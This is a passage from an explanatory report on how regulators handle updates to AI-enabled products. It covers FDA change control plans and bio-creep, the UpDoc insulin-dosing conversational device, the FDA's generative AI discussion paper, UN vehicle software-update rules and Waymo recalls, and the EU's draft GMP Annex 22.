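Suppose a plan requires only that each update be no more than one percentage point worse than the previous version. A device that starts with 90% sensitivity could fall to 80% after ten updates, even though each update passed. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when they test each new drug against the latest accepted one and allow it to be slightly worse.

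Sensitivity can decline even if the maker is careful. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the alarm less sensitive, so each round of improvement is likely to use up some of the permitted loss. Proper statistical tests slow the decline, because an update that is truly a full point worse will seldom pass. But an update that is half a point worse will usually pass if the test set is large enough, and ten such updates would lower sensitivity by five points.

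The FDA's guidance deals with the simplest version of the problem. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recently modified version. In the guidance's intensive-care example, the permitted loss is measured from the original. Under that rule, the alarm's performance could never fall below 89%, however many updates it had.

Even so, later updates can undo the device's gains. If the first update raised sensitivity to 95%, six later updates could each lower it by one percentage point, leaving it at 89%, and all six would pass both comparisons. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would prevent most of this decline, although the best recorded score usually overstates that version's true performance slightly because it is partly due to luck.

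Section 515C also prevents gradual changes to one company's device from carrying over to another's. A company that uses the device as a predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after it has gone through a later 510(k).

Bad updates can also pass by chance, even under a plan that allows no decline in performance. If the plan's test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates and the maker proposes twenty of them, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the plan compares each version only with the last, the worse version then becomes the standard for the next update.

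Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied both effects in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device*. They treated approval as an open-ended series of statistical tests, each relying on the data collected so far, and simulated automatic approval policies. Some were simple rules that a regulator might plausibly adopt, with no guarantee about errors over the whole series. Two others were designed to limit these errors. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportion of bad versions among those approved and among those used as benchmarks.

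The results first appeared in a 2019 preprint of the same title. Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. The two stricter policies controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates. They ration error across the series, partly through alpha-investing. The tester starts with a limited allowance for mistakes, uses some of it on each test, and regains some when an update proves acceptable. The tests therefore get harder to pass for a maker that proposes many poor updates.

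These were simulations, so they cannot show how often real devices have deteriorated in this way. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, points out that the guarantees also depend on the patients and the data staying the same. Hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change and epidemics arrive, and these changes are often the reason for retraining. The follow-up proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates and can withhold a prediction when performance becomes unreliable.

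As early as December 2020, the FDA began a joint project with Feng and a colleague at the University of California, San Francisco, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. Petrick, who later answered the webinar question about continuous learning, was one of the agency's collaborators. In its 2024 guidance, however, the agency leaves the choice of statistical method to the maker and does not ask for a limit on errors across all future updates. That matters little for a plan with two or three changes, but it would matter a great deal for software that kept proposing changes to itself.

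### Using the same test patients again

All these calculations assume that the test results are unbiased, but results become more biased as developers reuse a test set. Suppose developers test 20 candidate models on the same 500 episodes, and each model has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the models' errors are independent, the best model will score about 92.5% by luck alone. The developers then release that model and report an improvement that does not exist.

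Updates can also pass for reasons other than luck. Developers who see which patients a model missed can adjust the next model until it catches those patients, without improving it for other patients. If the test set contains few people with a particular condition, every update will pass with the same blind spot.

The FDA asks makers to keep the test data away from everyone who develops the model. If they plan to reuse the data, they must explain how they will avoid learning too much about it from the results. The guidance doesn't prescribe a method. A maker could collect new test patients for each update, but for a rare disease that might take years. It could have an outside body hold the data and report only whether each model passed. That reveals less than a score, though a long enough series of passes and failures would still reveal something about the data. The maker could also limit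 the number of attempts.

Test data goes out of date as well, and the FDA wants to know how makers will supplement or replace old data so that results reflect current patients. A score of 91% on this year's patients isn't comparable with 90% on those from five years ago, so the maker also has to run the original version and the previous version on the new data, which is easy if it has kept working copies of both.

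### What the public can see

Patients and hospitals see much less of this process than the FDA does. When a maker releases an update under its plan, it records the test results in its own quality system. The FDA may not look at the changed device again until the maker files its next submission, and even then it does not intend to re-review updates that followed the plan.

The public summaries of the original devices often give little information about the patients they were tested on. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 77 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and just 26 covered race or ethnicity. A hospital that doesn't know which patients the first version was tested on cannot tell whether a later version still works for its own patients.

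The FDA answers that its reviewers see the whole plan and that makers are entitled to keep trade secrets out of the published part. It also responded to requests for more openness. FDA staff said at the webinar that the final guidance has more detail than the draft on what to publish. The public summary should outline the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each update must reach and how users will be told about it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change and give the device's current performance.

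These are largely recommendations, and a maker can follow them without publishing the full results of any update. They would still help a hospital that kept the labelling for every version. The hospital could compare the sensitivity figures over several years and see whether they were falling, provided the maker had measured them on comparable patients each time.

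## UpDoc: a cleared conversational device with fixed dosing rules

UpDoc is prescription software that talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, while too much can lower it enough to cause seizures or death. Clinicians therefore tend to start with a small dose and raise it in steps, which normally takes a series of appointments or phone calls. UpDoc makes those adjustments while the patient is at home, following a plan the clinician has set.

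The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, after an 85-day review. The clearance included a predetermined change control plan. The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator whose users type in their readings. The FDA classifies UpDoc as a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator" because drug-dose calculators share a regulation with software for lung tests.

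### From a spoken reading to a dose

The clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for changing the dose and the response to symptoms. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing them in, or by chatting or speaking with the "UpDoc Agent". A Bluetooth meter or continuous glucose monitor can also send readings directly. UpDoc's cloud software applies the clinician's rule to this data to calculate the next dose.

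Suppose the clinician sets a target of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre for the morning reading, and a dose increase of 2 units whenever the last three readings average more than 130. A patient on 20 units reports 141, 138 and 150. The average is 143, so the software raises the dose to 22 units. By default, one change can't exceed 20%, or 4 units here, though the clinician may set a different limit. The clinician also sets how long the software must wait between increases, from 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin. The software can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

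UpDoc responds to reported symptoms by following the plan, without trying to diagnose them. If the plan covers a symptom, it determines whether the dose changes or the system locks. If the plan doesn't cover it, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Because every unlisted symptom gets the same cautious response, the designers didn't need to foresee everything a patient might report. But a locked app gives no dosing advice, so the patient has to be able to reach a clinician.

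In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy Innolitics infers from public records that the conversational part passes structured facts to the dosing rules. If so, the conversation is open-ended, but dosing, the step that could most directly hurt someone, is fixed. NASA's limiter on the F-15 restrained a network that was issuing commands, whereas UpDoc's agent doesn't choose a dose. For dosing, at least, UpDoc resembles the hospital pipeline in which a model reads the doctor's note and ordinary code does the rest. The company nonetheless markets an "agentic" platform, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

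### Six categories of change, of which five exist

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* introduces "six categories of modifications" that the company may make under its plan, but numbers only five. The company's summary also has five, so "six" is probably a mistake. The two documents describe them as follows.

| Category | Examples in the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
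|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target range, number of readings to average, highest dose a clinician can set, which symptoms count as signs of low glucose | Clinical decision logic stays the same |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, dosing ranges that follow updated guidelines | Only supported insulins and their configuration tables |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | Stays within the cleared dosing logic |
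| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, dashboards, icons, colours | Safety-critical tasks keep the same flow |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit, another glucose monitor, voice commands | Same types and quality of data |

Every change must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unaltered. It must also pass all of the company's automated tests. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, and no unit conversion may be wrong. These criteria are much easier to check than the statistical one in the FDA's intensive-care example, because a tester can compare the dose an arithmetic rule gives with the expected dose.

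Logic that always gives the same dose for the same inputs can still change substantially. For example, carbohydrate counting adds a calculation that d-Nav already had but UpDoc lacked at clearance. The symptom definitions are listed among the default values, but they matter more than that suggests. An unlisted symptom locks the system, so adding it to the list could replace a lock with a dose adjustment if the clinician's plan calls for one.

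For added languages, the plan covers patient instructions and the app's screens. If the company extended the change to spoken conversation, the agent would have to recognise numbers in Mandarin as reliably as in English, and a correct translation of the screens would not be evidence that it could.

None of the five categories covers replacing, retraining or re-prompting the software that conducts the conversation, so the ordinary rule on new submissions would apply to such a change.

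### Does the clearance cover a language model?

On 25 June 2026, six months after the clearance, the company announced what it called the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's letter, the company's summary and the FDA's decision summary refer only to chat, voice and the UpDoc Agent, and don't mention language models or AI.

There is other evidence that the product uses a large language model. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device*, a vendor's blog post, UpDoc described its platform in January 2024 as using several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. Innolitics uses "confirmed" in its title, but its analysis assumes that the announcement refers to K253281. However, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA "does not appear" to have authorised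 any generative AI device. MedTech Dive also wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way.

The FDA may have reviewed a language model without naming it in public, which would reconcile most of these accounts. If so, the clearance is a poor guide to the evidence a language model needs. The decision summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance "not applicable". The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity work and usability studies with patients and clinicians. The FDA found that users could operate the device safely, but the summary doesn't include the number of participants or any error rates.

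### A misheard reading

Fixed rules, even when applied correctly, will produce the wrong dose from a wrong reading. Suppose the same patient is on 20 units and has readings of 124, 127 and 115. The average is 122, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 133.7 and the dose rises to 22 units, which is well within the 20% limit.

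Mishearing "sixty" as "one sixty" would be worse. Sixty is dangerously low, and the plan would normally tell the patient to eat something sweet. The software would instead record a high reading, which could contribute to a higher dose.

The symptom lock has the same weak point. It protects a patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" only if the agent records a symptom. The agent could also tell the patient the wrong dose if it puts the new dose into its own words. The public documents do not explain how the software turns a dose into speech.

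A connected meter, which the documents describe, bypasses speech entirely. The app could also show each number and ask the patient to confirm it, but the documents do not describe such a step. The usability studies would probably have exposed frequent mishearing, but not rare mishearing. If the software got one spoken reading in 1,000 wrong and a patient gave one a day, the chance of at least one error in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Among 10,000 such patients there would be about 3,650 errors a year. Most would do no harm, but the deterministic dosing logic would not prevent any of them.

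### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's founders, Sharif Vakili and Ashwin Nayak, had earlier led a randomised trial of voice-guided insulin adjustment at Stanford. The company did not use the trial in its published case for clearance, stating in its summary that "no clinical testing was performed".

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues reported the results in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2023. They studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. For eight weeks, they assigned 16 to ordinary care and 16 to help from a voice application on an Amazon Alexa smart speaker.

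| Result | Voice application | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average adherence to insulin | 82.9% | 50.2% |

These differences are large for such a small trial. They support the idea that regular adjustment by voice works better than waiting for the next appointment. Some of the benefit may have come from frequent contact, which a nurse or a text message could also provide. The participants also knew which kind of help they were getting.

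The trial can't establish the safety of the cleared product. It ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it did not test the model that the company later described. It covered one daily insulin injection, while UpDoc also handles mealtime and mixed insulins. And even if none of the 16 users had been seriously harmed, the true rate could have been as high as about one patient in six, at 95% confidence.

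### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Eight months after clearing UpDoc, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or other content. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The agency states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance" and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers, so a maker cannot rely on any of them in an application.

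The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out four steps on the first axis:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a heart-disease risk score;
- information that does, such as advice to go to an emergency department;
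- actions under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous actions.

Software can rank high on one axis and low on another. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment by itself for a stroke. Advice on adjusting daily insulin, which is roughly what UpDoc provides, would rank high even though it is "just information".

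The FDA would look at what the software does to a user. An instruction would still be an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." The agency would also consider where a long conversation might realistically lead, because one that begins with general information can end in advice to change a dose.

### Ten elements and one question about agents

The FDA's approach to evidence before sale borrows from the way medicine examines doctors. Examiners test a trainee on a range of abilities, rather than on every patient they might meet, and then observe the trainee at work. The FDA would begin with benchmarks run on the finished device, not just on its underlying model. Innolitics describes ten elements, and each maker would use those that suit its device.

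| Group | Element | What tests might probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Sending patients to hospital too late or too readily |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, hidden instructions, needless refusals |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task performance | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
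| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
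| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agents | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

Tests of accents and implausible values would directly address misheard glucose readings. But "one fifty" is a plausible reading, so only the accent tests would be likely to catch that mistake.

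The last element would apply only to agents, by which the FDA means systems that plan and carry out multistep tasks, use outside tools or take a sequence of actions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency asks how the pass marks for such a system should reflect its independence, its tools, its human supervision and how one action leads to another. An agent that controls another device would be a medical device, but one that coordinates appointments might not be.

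Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. The agency has yet to say how many runs an agent must pass, or how a maker should sample from millions of possible sequences of steps.

Benchmarks would be followed by what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

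1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Let it run alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, known as shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. The first two suit a device that gives one answer much better than they suit an agent. If a hidden agent would have ordered a blood test and the real doctor did not, the agent has no result to use in its next step. From then on, the evaluation no longer follows the path the agent would have taken.

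### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if makers monitored their devices more closely after release. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in inputs or performance. The FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of this work, and how to evaluate that software.

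Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. It advises companies that would save money under this approach, but its point about the limits of a study before sale is sound, particularly for software that the supplier may change later.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an expert in device regulation, is more doubtful that it will happen. She points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

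Monitoring may catch a rare error only after it has reached many patients, and more effort only partly solves this. If a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 1,000 and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations a month, there is a 61% chance that a given month's sample contains no such error. Over a year the reviewers would almost certainly find one, but by then a busy service would have made many more with real patients. The trade therefore looks much better for mistakes that a clinician can reverse than for an insulin overdose.

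### When the supplier changes the model

The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product even when another company owns the underlying model. It asks which contracts and technical controls would let makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates.

After an update, a maker could rerun the original benchmarks and compare the scores. A change control plan might authorise some updates in advance, although Hall Render notes that makers may find changes to generative AI hard to specify fully. UpDoc's plan, for example, specifies changes to icons and insulin tables in some detail but has no category for a new conversational model.

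Innolitics suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to a model. Patients could use an altered model for most of a day before the test ran, and the test would detect only changes that affected the model's answers to the test questions.

The FDA also raises the possibility of voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", so the device makers that most need a file may not get one.

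### Objections and comments

Covington notes that the FDA does not explain when a generative AI function counts as a medical device, what evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Lenz raises what may be the most basic problem. Acceptance criteria normally come from a specification of what the product should do, but the FDA does not discuss how a maker should write one for software with such varied outputs. The same problem arose with adaptive controllers in aviation.

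In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar devices differently. It fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage makers to design around them. It also dislikes the word "competency", which could imply a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. Many of the FDA's ten elements could already be tested that way, so the disagreement may be more about what makers can claim than about what they must test.

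Provider groups were more concerned with who is responsible for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This matters for any device that relies on a clinician to catch its errors. UpDoc's clinician, for example, sets the plan but isn't on the call when the patient reads out a number.

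*GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. When Reuter (2026) surveyed them on 3 November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the agency was still only planning to develop the policy. Covington warns that this could take years. The FDA took more than five years to move from a discussion paper on change control plans to final guidance, but it had begun authorising individual plans by 2020. If the new policy follows the same course, individual clearances will set the practical rules for conversational devices well before any guidance does, and other makers will have to infer those rules from public summaries as brief as UpDoc's.

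## Cars: approving the maker's process for updates

The FDA's change control plans work only for changes that a maker can list in advance, and DO-178C requires aircraft makers to verify each version again. Under UN vehicle rules, an authority instead audits the organisation that makes the changes, then lets that organisation judge which updates need approval.

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority tests a sample of each type of vehicle and approves the type before sale. This suited cars whose design was final when they left the factory, but a car that downloads new braking software overnight may no longer match the one the authority tested. UN Regulation No. 156, which addresses this problem, took effect on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021) and covers cars, lorries, trailers and tractors.

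### The audit and the certificate

Under No. 156, a maker needs a certificate for its software update management system as well as an approval for the vehicle type. The system is the set of procedures the company uses to identify, test, record and deliver updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes an audit-based assessment in which the maker submits its management system and the agency interviews the people involved. An authority also tests a vehicle to check that the maker has put its documented measures into practice.

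The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check on the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. But under *UN Regulation No. 156*, vehicle approvals the maker already holds stay valid when the certificate expires, so a lapse affects the maker's next model more than cars already on the road.

Members of the UN agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but several oppose automatic recognition of these certificates, according to *UN R156* (2025) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In 2026 Germany described a case in which one authority had issued the certificate and another the vehicle approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that the same authority issue both. The UK objected that this would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities,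 according to summaries on the site. Germany's worry is understandable, since a second authority can remeasure a braking distance much more easily than it can repeat an audit of a whole company.

### Linking an approval to software versions

One approved function may depend on software in several of a car's control units. No. 156 therefore provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of RX79SWIN for steering, which falls under Regulation No. 79. The maker keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, with checksums that reveal any alteration. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port.

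The identifier changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that an update to the steering software doesn't affect the approval, it records the new software versions but keeps the same identifier. An inspector can therefore tell from the identifier what the maker decided, but can't use it to check whether that decision was correct.

Countries are still extending this scheme. In November 2025 they voted 42 to none to amend No. 156. For updates to cars already on the road, the amended rules call for an identifier for each approval the maker assesses, unless the maker plans no updates to that system. A May 2026 proposal would amend 13 regulations, including those on brakes, steering and automatic emergency braking, to add provisions on software identification and software updates.

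### One update to emergency braking

Suppose drivers complain that their cars brake hard for shadows and steel plates in the road. The maker writes an update that makes the car wait an extra 0.2 seconds to confirm an obstacle is real. With the original software, the car braked at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h and stopped 2 metres short of a stationary target. With the update, it travels another 2.8 metres before braking, so it would hit the target at about 13 km/h.

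The maker first has to identify every system the update could affect. The same camera software might also serve the lane-keeping function, for example. It must then consider three questions:

- Do any entries in the documents behind the approval need to change?
- Do the old test results no longer cover the updated vehicle?
- Does a change to any function affect the vehicle's approval?

The second question decides this case, because the old tests measured a car that braked sooner. The maker has to ask the authority that approved the braking system. UN regulations generally let the authority either accept that the modified vehicle still complies or require a new test report. If the braking rules require the car to avoid this collision, the engineers have to shorten the wait or fix the false alarms another way.

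If a redesigned update passes, the authority extends the approval, and the maker changes the identifier and updates its register. Cars already on the road may raise another legal problem, because national registration law also governs them. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to harmonise those laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval.

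Before sending the update, the maker checks it against the last known hardware and software of each target car. The maker must be able to tell the owner what the update will change and how long installation will take. The car must have enough power to finish the installation, and if driving during that time would be unsafe, it must not be drivable. If the installation fails, the car has to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, but this safeguard would not be triggered by an update that installed correctly and then made the car brake badly.

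The outcome depends heavily on the maker's own assessment, as three possible updates to the same car show.

| Update | Likely assessment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault in a log that only mechanics read | No approved function changes, and the old tests still apply | The maker tests it, records its reasons and sends it |
| Wait longer before emergency braking | The old test results no longer apply | The authority decides whether to extend the approval |
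| Add lane changes to a system the driver supervises | The car gains a function it lacked at approval | The authority decides on an extension or a new approval |

### Cars that choose their own manoeuvres

A braking test has a target, a speed and a required result. But an automated driving system decides when to merge, overtake or go around a parked van, and nobody can list every situation in which it will do so. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, therefore supplement tests with documents in which the maker demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

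The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for an international regulation on fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that it would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is open to countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States.

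No. 185 starts at Level 3, where the driver can look away but must take over when alerted. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that makers must show, mainly through a safety case, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the maker's safety management system, and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

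These parts would all apply to a hazard such as a motorway ramp closed with cones. In the safety case, the maker would argue, with evidence, that its car recognises closures. Simulations could vary the number and position of the cones, and track and road tests would check whether the results hold for a real car. Auditors would examine whether the company has a reliable way of finding and acting on such hazards. After release, the maker would have to monitor the fleet and report problems, which could lead to a correction if cars mishandled a layout that nobody had simulated.

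Parts of the text still need work. In October 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions match no requirement. "System updates and thresholds" is listed for the second phase of the work, with final drafts due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

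### Does the UN allow a car to learn while it drives?

UN session reports on No. 185 from January, March and May 2026 mention no rule on systems that learn while in use. A working party has also discussed guidance on AI in vehicles, but according to one of its session reports, members were still asking what status such a document should have.

No. 156 doesn't mention learning either, but its definitions hardly allow for it. It defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including changes to configuration parameters, but a model that adjusts itself on the road receives no package. The maker must also be able to verify that the software in the car matches the maker's register, and after a day of learning the parameters would no longer match their checksum. The maker could keep the learned values in a separate file outside the register, but then the register would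 omit the part of the software most likely to change the car's behaviour.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed another approach, an "AI Management System" that would cover a maker's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would assess these processes and would not have to approve each model update again. This would extend the reasoning of No. 156 to retrained models, but not obviously to a car that learns by itself, since the maker could not test a version before the car began using it.

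The same month, Japan raised a related problem with some new systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions. It warned that investigators may be unable to see why such a model acted as it did or to reproduce an accident. That would weaken a process approval in particular, because the maker can correct a fault only after finding its cause. Japan proposed identifying and discussing the issues before considering amendments.

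### Recalls in the United States

American makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted in March that the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, safety management and work zones.

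In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because their software could take them into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The incidents occurred in San Francisco and Phoenix, but ABC7 Los Angeles reported that all the recalled vehicles had the defect (2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). WFTV counted it as Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months (2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*).

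The lasting remedy for a defect like this is better software, but a recall can begin before the maker has written it. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an undated account in The Machine Record, describes two recalls, one of which may be the June recall. Waymo had already sent out an update for a defect involving emergency commands, but was still developing a remedy for driving in closed freeway lanes. Days earlier, California had barred its robotaxis from state freeways, which protected the public while Waymo worked on the software.

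A safety case might have exposed the problem earlier, because roadworks are common and a reviewer could easily have asked about closed ramps. The American approach is faster, because Waymo needs no federal approval before it installs a correction, while a European maker might have to wait for an authority to extend its approval. Recalls also make defects public, whereas the update records under No. 156 are available to authorities and their technical services.

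### What an audit can promise about one update

An audit can establish that a company has a sound procedure for testing updates, recording its decisions and tracing which cars received which version, but not that the company judged a particular update correctly. If a maker sends 30 updates a year during a three-year certificate and wrongly decides that five of the 90 don't affect its approvals, an auditor who picks ten of the 90 at random has only a 45% chance of seeing any of those five.

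The maker also has an incentive to record that an update doesn't affect an approval, because it can then send the update that night instead of possibly waiting for new tests. Having to write down its reasons makes a dishonest answer riskier, but an honest engineer under pressure can still choose the convenient answer.

No. 156 does not require makers to try an update on a few cars first, though a careful maker would. Even such a trial reveals only frequent faults. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day for a week without a failure, the maker has 7,000 hours of evidence. By the 3/T rule used earlier for aircraft, the true failure rate could still be one failure in about 2,300 hours. If the maker then sent the update to a million cars, each driven an hour a day, that rate would mean about 430 failures a day. The European Commission has proposed that makers of automated vehicles have an emergency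 recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet.

Near-crashes could reveal a bad update sooner than crashes because they are more common. In October 2026, the Commission presented research using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one example of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time. But it would probably not have flagged a robotaxi entering an empty, closed lane, because there was no vehicle ahead.

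## Drug manufacturing and industrial safety: rules that exclude changing software

UN vehicle rules let an audited carmaker judge many of its own updates, whereas European drug regulators have proposed restricting the software itself. For the tasks that matter most to patients, a drug factory could use an AI model only if the model stops learning before use and always gives the same answer to the same input. Industrial safety standards have discouraged self-changing software since at least 2010.

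The drug proposal is a draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which govern how companies make medicines. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include authorities well beyond Europe. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that companies exporting medicines to the EU must follow EU GMP wherever their factories are.

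### What the draft excludes

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models trained on data. An older annex on computerised systems still covers ordinary programmed code.

Under the draft, a model must be static, which excludes any that "continuously and automatically learn and adapt performance during use". It must also be deterministic, so that identical inputs "provide identical outputs". The draft says that models that fail either test "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and it repeats this wording for generative AI and large language models.

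The two tests are separate. A frozen language model that picks its words partly at random is "learned AI" in the FAA's main sense, so it passes the first test and fails the second. If the randomness were turned off and the machine handled no other requests, the model might pass both, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

Drapeau notes that the word "agent" appears nowhere in the draft's six pages. The draft excludes an agent built on a language model because it is generative, and one that takes different routes through the same task because its output varies. An agent that edits its own instructions is harder to classify. It could meet the glossary's definition of a static model, whose parameters "have been finally set", but the scope section excludes any model that adapts by taking in new data. The scope section seems the better guide to what the drafters meant.

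### Approving a model that inspects vials

Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug, and trained inspectors check the vials for cracks. The company wants a camera and a frozen image model to do this inspection.

An expert in the process first describes the task and the full range of vials the model will inspect, including rare variations. The expert then sets the pass marks, which the company must approve before acceptance testing begins. The pass marks can't be lower than what the existing process achieves, so if the inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, the model has to catch at least 92%. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes, so many would have to test their inspectors before they could test the model.

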